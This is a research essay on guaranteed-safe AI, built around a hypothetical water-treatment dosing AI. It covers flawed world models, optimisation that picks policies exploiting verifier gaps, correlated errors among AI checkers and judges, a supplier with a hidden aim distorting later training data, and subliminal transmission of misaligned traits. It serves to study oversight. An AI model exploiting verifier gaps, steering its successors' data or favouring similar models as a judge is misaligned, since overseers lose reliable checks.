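### Errors that pass the simple checks

The supplier may leave out a variable. Manure from farms can put ammonia into a river, and ammonia reacts with chlorine. If nobody measured ammonia, the model may contain only temperature, flow and organic matter. The verifier can then examine every state the model allows without finding one in which a manure spill uses up the chlorine.

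The model can also leave out limits on what the dosing AI can see. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a language model wrote a version of tic-tac-toe as computer code without being told the rule that hides some information from the players. The code predicted the effect of every move correctly but was right about what a player could see only 2% of the time. Checking the moves could not reveal this error, because a player's view is not part of a move's result. Similarly, a model of the plant could describe the tanks perfectly but wrongly assume that the outlet sensor has no delay.

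The supplier may also confuse cause and effect. Suppose operators have always added 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre to clean water, which leaves 1.0 at the outlet, and 4 milligrams to dirty water, which leaves 0.8. A model that attributes the difference to the dose alone fits these records and implies that a smaller dose leaves more chlorine. The verifier could then approve a dosing AI that adds 2 milligrams to dirty water. But dirty water uses up 3.2 milligrams, so no chlorine would reach the outlet. The model's forecasts are accurate while dosing follows the operators' old habits, but fail once the dosing AI departs from them. A chemist would spot this mistake at once, but a similar one about water prices and the factory's behaviour would be harder to see.

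Sometimes the supplier adds something to the model that doesn't exist in reality. If it has read about plants where an operator corrects every low reading within 20 minutes, it might include such an operator in its model of a plant that nobody staffs at night. The proof would assume these corrections, and the proved bound would be too low.

Finally, the supplier may be too confident about conditions outside its data. Suppose chlorine demand rises steadily with temperature up to 21 °C, where the records stop. The supplier might extend the line and predict a demand between 1.2 and 1.4 milligrams at 26 °C, when the true figure is 2.5. The verifier takes that range as a premise, so it can check every value in the range and still miss the true one.

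### Valid models of the wrong situation

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as programs that include probabilities, and they expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested a similar idea by asking five language models to write formal models of situations described in plain language. Each formal model had to list the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probabilities of the next state and what each player observes.

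The researchers analysed 410 first attempts. Of these, 135 concerned nine small games with known rules, 135 concerned practical situations such as sharing scarce resources, and 140 concerned situations that depend on cultural norms. A program checked whether each model ran and was internally consistent. In the games, 134 of the 135 models passed, compared with 104 of 135 for the practical situations and 125 of 140 for the cultural ones.

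Djaffal and colleagues had written a reference model for each game, so they could also check whether the valid models were faithful. They matched players, states and actions that had different names in the two models, and measured coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference justifies. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. A model that reproduced the whole reference but added nine times as much material would have coverage of 1, precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

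The 134 valid game models had a mean F1 of 0.366 and a median of 0.178. Only 28 matched the reference exactly. The table gives each language model's exact matches out of 27 attempts, with its average coverage and precision.

| Language model | Exact matches in games | Coverage in games | Precision in games | Coverage in practical situations | Precision in practical situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
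| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

In the games, the language models mostly added structure. One game had two bid levels, and its description ruled out inventing others. Claude Opus 5 nevertheless produced a model with four bid levels and 101 states, which changed the strategies available to the players. In the practical situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out, and Claude Opus 5 again added more than the others. (The researchers scored these situations against lists of expected features, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for the games.)

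At the plant, an omission would be more worrying than an addition, because a hazard missing from the model cannot raise the proved risk bound. Added structure can make the bound too high if it resembles an extra hazard, or too low if it resembles a helpful operator who doesn't exist.

The language models also disagreed about whether chance played any part. Claude Opus 5's models included random events in 10 of the 11 practical situations, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did so in only one. If a model has no randomness and a fixed starting point, the probability of a breach under a fixed policy is either 0 or 1. The choice between the two suppliers could therefore determine what kind of certificate the managers received.

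Changing only the country named in a description could also change the model. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel office receives an unverified complaint about a manager. Llama 3.3's model for one location had a two-step path from the evidence to punishment, while its model for another had a chain of 16 states. Djaffal and colleagues do not claim that such changes are unjustified, because nobody has independently reviewed them yet.

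The researchers made the nine small games by hand. They switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning for the games, so the language models might have done better with it. The comparison with the reference covers only the first three steps, and a low F1 does not always indicate an error. The scoring penalises a model that divides a situation more finely than the reference does, and three of ten hand-written models in a trial of the scoring got only 0.68 to 0.78. Agreement also varied more between games than between language models, which the researchers take as a sign that some games have several reasonable formalisations.

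The researchers have designed a review of the open-ended situations by human annotators but have not yet carried it out. The automated checks used in its place passed almost everything. The study also did not measure whether the differences led to worse decisions. None of the language models was a Scientist AI, and they worked from short descriptions, not years of records. The study shows that a consistent model may still differ greatly from the intended one, but it does not estimate how often certificates would fail.

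### Formal models of software

Researchers have measured the same gap in software engineering. TLA+ is a language for describing how a computer system can behave, and a model checker is a program that can explore every state a description allows. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to write TLA+ from plain-language descriptions of 100 systems. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote grammatical TLA+ 87% of the time, but only 16% of its descriptions passed the model checker. That figure rose to 26% when the researchers supplied the names the checker expected.

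Mismatched names caused most of the failures, so the low pass rates partly reflect labelling rather than misunderstanding. Eighteen of the 30 passes from the three strongest language models also showed little, because in nine the system never left its starting state and in another nine the checker tested only basic properties that don't describe behaviour. A plant could receive an equally uninformative certificate if its model never let the river change.

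Claude Opus 4.5 is older than the Claude Opus 5 that Djaffal and colleagues tested, and newer language models may do better. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models and found even lower scores, with at best 26.6% of the output grammatical and 8.6% correct. *ALIAS* (2026) also points out that public benchmarks take their specifications from public code repositories, so a language model may have seen the answers in training, whereas a supplier modelling the town's river would not have.

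*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI systems could model real software. It compared their models with logs of what the software did, because a model can run without errors and still describe the wrong system. The AI systems did well on small components, such as a 213-line lock that stops two processes from using the same resource at once. They struggled with larger ones, such as a 2,159-line program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. The AI systems could read the source code, which determines most of what a program does, but a supplier modelling a river has no source code to consult.

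Automatic feedback helps mainly with syntax. *Agent2World* (2025) reports that adding validators can greatly improve the syntax of generated world models, but that the models remain of limited use unless the system also gathers thorough knowledge of the subject.

### How optimisation finds the errors

An error in the model might do little harm if the dosing AI happened never to encounter it. But the plant's developers search for a policy (a rule that sets the dose in every situation) that performs well and passes the verifier, and this search tends to favour policies that benefit from the model's mistakes.

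Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developers have 1,000 candidate policies and score each by how much it saves on chemicals. Of these, 100 are safe. The other 900 save more than any of the safe ones, but let the chlorine fall too low. The model is quite accurate, so the verifier passes all the safe policies and has only a 1% chance of wrongly passing any unsafe one. The developers choose the highest-scoring policy that passes. They get a safe one only if the verifier rejects all 900 unsafe policies, which has a probability of

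0.99⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012

so they choose an unsafe policy with a probability of about 99.99%.

On average, nine unsafe policies pass alongside the 100 safe ones. If the developers picked at random from those that passed, they would get an unsafe policy only about 8% of the time. The rest of the risk comes from choosing the policy with the highest score. To bring the probability below 1%, the verifier would have to pass no more than about one unsafe policy in 90,000.

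The calculation assumes that the 900 mistakes are independent. If there were instead a 1% chance of a single fault that let all 900 through, the developers would choose an unsafe policy only 1% of the time. A real fault is likely to fall between these extremes. A missing clause about blooms would let through the policies that save chlorine on hot days, and one of those would be enough for an unsafe choice. The same thing can happen without a list of candidates if the developers repeatedly revise one dosing AI until it passes, because each failed version is a rejected candidate.

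In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger in AI agents that plan with learned world models. Errors can build up over an imagined sequence of events, and optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. In their example, a robot's model loses track of an obstacle that is out of sight and so predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and the robot may detect the obstacle too late to stop. They add that a model trained to predict only what matters for a task may omit facts that matter for safety.

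Aguilar Martín measured the effect of leaving one rule out of a model of a small board game. The rule was an added tie-break that decides the winner by the pieces left when the game reaches its move limit. It decided about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of those between competent ones. A language model wrote the game as code from rules that omitted the tie-break. When none of the random games used to test the code included a tie-break, the code predicted every move correctly and passed.

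A planner using the incomplete rules then played against one using the true rules. It scored only 40.4%, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true rules, even though the incomplete rules were right about at least 98% of the positions that came up. (These figures come from a hand-built equivalent of the AI-written code, which isolated the effect of the missing rule.) The test had sampled positions that random players reach, but the missing rule mattered in positions that skilled play led to.

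The chance that a test misses such a rule is (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the chance that one sampled game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the test. The expected harm is this chance multiplied by the harm the rule does if missed. If r is 2.5%, a test of 20 games has a 60% chance of missing the rule, and a test of 200 games has a 0.6% chance. At the plant, if one day in 1,000 were hot enough for a bloom, a test on 365 randomly chosen days would have a 69% chance of including no such day. A test on 365 consecutive days would be even more likely to include none, because hot days come in clusters.

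More examples did not fix the code. Language models of two sizes from the same family wrote down the rules they had been told but never worked out the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it. Scientist AI is supposed to infer such rules from records, but its developers have not yet reported results showing whether it can.

Planning with a poor model can be worse than using no model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared several ways of choosing actions in a small simulated task. A planner that looked ahead using AI-written code scored 7.5, the same as one that used the true rules. A rule of thumb with no model scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. A planner that asked a language model to predict each next state scored 0.0, although unreadable replies caused an unknown part of that failure.

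The certified system can exploit the safety specification in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a convenient stand-in for harm may track real harm closely in normal use but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the stand-in. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the certified system is good at planning. A model of the river needs to be accurate for the same reason.

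### Could any model of an open world be accurate enough?

Some critics think accuracy of this kind is out of reach. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their guarantee covered only bugs in the program, not a short circuit in the computer or the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

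Many of the threats that worry AI researchers involve people, which makes them much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm someone, researchers would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but expects it to transform modelling only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late.

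In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a milder criticism. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that the essay replaces modest proposals with impossible ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would not require simulating a human body. Dickson also contrasts rough estimates with guarantees of zero failures, whereas the definition of guaranteed-safe AI accepts an upper bound on the probability of failure. These replies work for narrow uses, such as the chemistry inside a tank, but less well for a river that depends on what farmers and factory owners do.

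Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. This works for uncertainty the supplier knows about, but the guarantee may then be too weak to help. If the model allows any chlorine demand between 0.3 and 3 milligrams on hot days, the verifier might prove only that the risk of a breach is below 30%, which reflects the uncertainty but is of little use to the managers. If the supplier doesn't know about the ammonia, the model won't include any uncertainty about it.

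They also argue that the most feared scenarios involve an AI that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a good argument that such models could exist, but it doesn't show that they could support a guarantee. An AI planning an attack needs to find only one weakness, while a guarantee has to account for all of them. The AI can also watch what happens and correct its mistakes, whereas the plant's certificate has to cover 1,000 decisions in advance. The system most likely to have such a model would be a very capable AI, so people would have to decide whether to trust the model it gave them.

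Some safety strategies assume far more than others, so it isn't enough to reply that every strategy rests on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. An operator who tests the water every hour and adjusts the treatment dose has to assume that the test is accurate and that the water won't change too much within the hour. Certifying safety for the whole week requires assuming much more about the river.

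The managers could limit what they ask the certificate to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that, for models based on physics, the specification should also require the system to stay within conditions where the theory is known to be accurate. At the plant, the certificate might apply only while the water is below 22 °C, with an operator taking over on hotter days. This would deal with the blooms, because the managers can see where their temperature records stop. But if neither the supplier nor the managers knew that ammonia mattered, nobody would think to set a limit on it.

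## What changes when many certificates rest on the same world model?

If nobody knows that ammonia matters, leaving it out of the model makes one town's certificate unreliable. But a good supplier would have other customers, and those towns might use its general model of how river water uses up chlorine and add their own temperatures and flows. An omission in the general model would affect every town that used it.

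### One hundred towns

Suppose that 100 towns each certify a dosing AI, and that any world model has a 1% chance of leaving out a critical hazard. The towns could each use a separate model, with independent omissions, or they could all use the same one. Either way, one system on average is wrongly certified, because 100 × 0.01 = 1. The averages hide a large difference:

| | 100 independent models | One shared model |
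|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongly certified systems | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that there are none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that there are more than five | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Which arrangement is safer depends on how harm increases with the number of faulty certificates. If the country has enough water tankers to supply five towns in an emergency, separate models are safer, because the chance that more than five towns will need water is about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in 100 for a shared model. If the 100 systems instead controlled laboratories where a single escape could start a pandemic, a shared model would be much safer, because the chance of at least one faulty certificate would be 1%, compared with 63% for separate models.

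The timing of the hazard matters too. A farm usually spills manure into one river at a time, so if all 100 towns had overlooked ammonia, the first to get into trouble could warn the others. A heatwave could cause algal blooms in dozens of rivers in the same week, leaving no time for a warning.

### Two checkers with a common weakness

The towns might pay for a second check on each model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual arithmetic for redundant parts. If two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two independent checkers that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million.

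Now suppose that 10% of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both of them. The chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.0009)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Nearly all of this comes from the common cause, so a third checker with the same weakness would hardly help, whereas a third checker independent of both would reduce the chance to one in ten million. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a similar model for groups of AI agents, in which the agents' answers are all right or all wrong together with some fixed probability and are otherwise independent.

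Engineers call this common-cause failure, meaning that several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. It also happens in hardware. One aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system that had been tripled for safety.

Checkers can fail together even if they share no components. Suppose one model in 100 has a gap that is hard to spot, and each of two checkers misses 10% of these gaps but never misses an easy one. Each checker then fails once in 1,000 cases, as before. Even if their misses on the hard cases are independent, both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, which is again one in 10,000.

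### Programs written separately

The aircraft example comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The paper tested a popular idea in software engineering: if several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote on the results, the vote should be very reliable, provided that the programs fail independently.

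Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

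Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the statistics in the paper imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. Drawing programs from two universities did not help, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

The students made the same mistakes for ordinary reasons. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some who checked whether three points lay on a line looked for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. About half the faults occurred in more than one program, perhaps because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

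Knight and Leveson warned that their result concerned one small program and that voting might still help, though less than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The researchers used 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

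Voting among diverse programs still reduced failures about threefold. A single program failed on average 387 times in a million tests, and a vote among three failed 131 times. In about two-thirds of the possible groups of three, the vote never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, as the usual calculation assumes, the average for groups of three would have been less than one failure per million tests, an improvement of several hundredfold.

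The towns couldn't easily measure how often their own two checkers fail together. As with the river model's error rate, it would take about three million cases without a joint failure to show that the rate is at most one in a million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures where software has to be this reliable, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to make up for that.

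### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of language models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

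Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more alike. More accurate models were also more alike, even across companies. In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have left out 0.3%. Some of that gap is legitimate, because some applicants would suit none of the firms.

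Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If two models agree on 70% of questions and their expected agreement is 40%, their similarity is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probability that each model assigns to every possible answer. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

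Goel and colleagues also had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An AI that resembles the supplier could likewise be too generous to the supplier's river model. The researchers caution that they have shown correlation, not causation, and that their measure of similarity covers only multiple-choice questions.

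More recent measurements use tasks that are closer to building a world model:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The errors of any two models had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82, although some of the questions may have appeared in the models' training data.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 after corrections for extreme values. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others, unlike in the data of Kim and colleagues.
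- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checkers each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent checkers would. If the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If it fails exactly when only one of the first two fails, they never all fail together. Three fully independent checkers would all fail together an eighth of the time.

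Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical method based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With so few cases, Chen puts the true rate between 3% and 8%.

None of these studies tested a supplier of world models, and their findings on exam questions may not apply to models of rivers. Still, they make it unreasonable to assume that two AI suppliers are independent just because they come from different companies.

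### Credit models before 2008

The best-known example of many institutions relying on similar models is the credit market before the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders assessed borrowers with increasingly similar methods. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale compare these methods to a single crop that one pest can destroy, and write that they "failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed. Models of large pools of loans also had a technical weakness that Chen likens to his own result, because the correlation that fitted ordinary losses was too low to account for the worst ones.

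The comparison has limits. Falling house prices hurt many borrowers at once, so defaults would have been widespread even if every lender had used a different model. Banks were also exposed to one another's losses, while a dosing error in one town usually doesn't harm the next. Many of the people using the models profited from optimistic results, though this difference is smaller than it looks, since water plant managers also want a low risk figure. Citron and Pasquale's remark is an analogy and doesn't separate the losses caused by similar models from the rest.

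Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm, can do harm even without a crisis. In their example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor. Each firm does better with the vendor's ranking, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the second firm to hire has to take the next name on a list that may be wrong, while a fresh ranking would have given it another chance to spot the best remaining candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the vendor even though they would hire better people overall if neither did.

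Towns don't compete for the same river, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but they can face a similar conflict between private and shared interests. Suppose a shared model has a 0.8% chance of missing a hazard and a town's own model has a 1% chance. Each town is better off with the shared model, but if they all choose it, the chance that more than five are wrongly certified rises from 0.05% to 0.8%.

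Other researchers doubt that monoculture is so harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most harm it could do in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk does not seem grave. Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence with the philosopher Brian Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which points out that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. This defence doesn't apply to water plants, because the number of failures isn't fixed and all 100 could fail.

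### The case for sharing

Other arguments for a shared model do apply here. The first is that more people can examine it. In the earlier example, a town could test 50 of its model's 1,000 entries, which gave it a 10% chance of finding at least one of two bad entries. One hundred towns sharing a model could run 5,000 tests, enough to check every entry five times. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point about hiring, that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when the results depend on one algorithm than when they depend on many interacting ones.

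However, the towns would have to run those tests. If each assumed the others had, the shared model could get less testing than a single town would have given its own model.

The towns could also pool their data. The supplier missed the bloom because one river's records contained only cool summers. Records from 100 rivers would probably include some hot summers, so the shared model might include a hazard that most separate models would omit.

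Repairs are also quicker. If a chemist in one town discovered the problem with ammonia, the supplier could correct the shared model once and the verifier could recheck all 100 dosing AIs against it. With separate models, every town would have to find out whether its own had the same gap. But until the AIs were rechecked against the corrected shared model, all 100 certificates would be in doubt, and 100 plants might need their backup operators on the same day. A faulty repair would also reach every town, unless the supplier released it to a few first.

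Finally, shared models make certificates comparable. If one dosing AI has a proved risk of 0.01% and another has 0.05%, the town can conclude that the first is safer only if both figures come from the same world model. Otherwise the difference could come from the world models, since the language models that Djaffal and colleagues tested disagreed even about whether chance played a part.

Sharing also gives people more reason to attack or exploit the model. Someone who plants a false entry corrupts 100 certificates with the effort needed to corrupt one. If 100 developers search the same model for cheap dosing policies that pass the verifier, one of them is more likely to find a flaw, and the others can copy the policy.

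How much more accurate a shared model must be depends on the harm the towns fear most. If total harm is the number of failures, any improvement is enough. If one failure anywhere would be a disaster, the shared model is safer even without an improvement. The five-tanker case is harder because the danger is many failures at once. To be as safe there as 100 independent models, the shared model would need about a 0.05% chance of missing the hazard, roughly a nineteenth of the original 1%.

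The evidence on correlated errors suggests that the separate models would not really be independent, which makes this target easier to reach. Suppose that 10% of their omissions have a cause that affects all 100 towns. The chance of more than five wrongly certified systems is then 0.1% from the common cause and about 0.03% from separate omissions, or 0.13% in total. To match that, the shared model would only have to be about eight times as reliable as a separate one. Pooled tests and records might make that possible for rivers, but it would be much harder for a model of an economy, where towns cannot simply take samples to check an entry.

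### What different data, methods and builders can add

Training a second Predictor on different data helps most against the errors that matter most here. Two Scientist AI Predictors with the same starting belief and the same records would both be trained to approximate the same posterior, so the better their training works, the more alike they become. In the bloom example, both would give a probability of 11%. Training the second from a different random start would protect only against errors that training had failed to remove, while records from a warmer river could change the estimate itself.

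Different methods help if different cases are hard for each. A statistical model may fail at temperatures outside its records, while a chemist's equations may fail when the water contains a substance that the chemist didn't consider. If the hard cases never overlapped, the two would never fail together, which is better than independence. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them.

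Using different builders protects against one company's carelessness or a hidden aim in one supplier. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI systems that write and test software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same underlying models, and test against the same benchmarks. It cites a study in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict. It also notes that all the models in such a group judge the software against the same specification. If the towns' specification set no limit on lead, every supplier could leave lead out of its model.

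The towns could get more from diverse models if the verifier required the dosing AI to meet the specification in every model, instead of relying on a majority vote. Majority voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not show which one. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows a set of world models, and a single model that included the bloom would be enough to expose a dangerous policy, even if the verifier didn't know which model was right.

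Engineers have used disagreement between programs to detect possible errors for decades. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that one can combine many hiring algorithms into a single shared one that performs at least as well as the separate ones would, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

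If three models each had a 1% chance of missing the hazard and 10% of those omissions had a common cause, all three would miss it with a probability of about 0.1%. That is close to the probability at which sharing one model becomes safer for the towns with five tankers. The drawback of using three models is that a nonexistent hazard in any of them could prevent a safe dosing AI from being certified.

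## What happens when each AI helps to build the next one?

Whether the towns share one river model or buy several, they will replace their suppliers from time to time, and each new supplier will learn partly from records that the old one helped to create. In a single round of certification, influence runs one way, from the records to the supplier to the river model to the certificate. Over several rounds it becomes a loop, because the certificate affects how the plant runs and the plant's records help to train the next supplier.

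### From the certificate back into the records

The loop can correct mistakes. The first supplier gave algal blooms a probability of 11% because the plant had no records of days above 22 °C. Suppose a hot summer follows, and chlorine demand doubles on 90% of hot days if blooms are real and on 1% if they are not. After one recorded hot day with doubled demand, the next supplier should put the probability of blooms at 92%.

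Suppose instead that the sensor fails on three hot days and the plant's software fills the gaps with the old supplier's forecasts of ordinary demand. Ordinary demand on a hot day is about ten times as likely without blooms as with them. If the new supplier mistakes the three forecasts for measurements, its estimated probability of blooms falls from 11% to about 0.01%, although nobody has learned anything new about the river.

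Tags that separate facts from claims solve this problem if the tags are correct. When a forecast of ordinary demand is recorded only as the old supplier's claim, the new supplier can work out that its predecessor would have made the same forecast whether or not blooms were real, so the probability stays at 11%. But after several generations of cleaning and merging files, people may no longer know which figures came from a sensor.

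An AI can affect the next one's data without leaving a false record to tag. If the river model doesn't mention ammonia, nobody has a reason to buy an ammonia sensor, so the next supplier's records will lack ammonia too. If the certificate applies only below 22 °C, the company might discard the records of hotter days as unusual operation, and the next supplier would have as little data on hot days as the previous one.

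### What a fixed dataset rules out

Consequence invariance forbids rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset for each training run. Later observations can only go into a larger dataset for a new run. That dataset must contain all of the old one, so a successor cannot lose records that its predecessor had. Bengio and colleagues add that a run does not reward manipulating future data, because those data cannot affect it.

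The mathematics excludes any causal model in which a Predictor's released answers help to cause the records in its own dataset. Neither supplier's answers can therefore have caused the records that trained that supplier. But the first supplier's answers can cause some of the records in the larger dataset that trains the second, without breaking the rule in either run.

The safety argument also assumes that nobody has engineered the data, and this has to be true again each time the dataset grows. If the first supplier had a hidden aim and steered the plant or its record-keeping, the second could approximate its own posterior perfectly and still give distorted answers. The guarantee covers a single Predictor and doesn't extend to a series of them.

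People can also create a feedback loop between runs. The written rule covers the training objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions. A company could follow it in every run and still create a loop by trying ten designs each year, keeping the one whose river models sold best, and basing the next year's designs on it. If towns prefer low estimates of risk, the best-selling models will tend to come from the design that gives the lowest estimates.

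Suppose, with invented figures, that the log-odds the designs assign to a breach vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the middle, so choosing it each year lowers the log-odds by an average of about 0.31. After five years, a risk that the original design put at 1% would be put at about 0.2%, even though no supplier was pursuing an aim and nobody decided to understate the danger.

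### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far the old supplier has influenced the new one through what the records say about the river. Experiments with language models suggest that influence can also pass through data unrelated to the subject. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way.

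Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, and not between models with independent starting points. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why. In simplified form, let θ be the parameters that the two models share at the start, and θ + δ the teacher's parameters after it has acquired the trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter. A small training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs moves the student by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between that movement and δ is

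δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The argument doesn't work if the two models start from different parameters, because δ then no longer describes the gap between them.

Researchers have since disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of the model's own parameters. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the opening instruction. One student named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when it saw the same instruction as in training, but in 13% when it saw none, compared with 9% before training.

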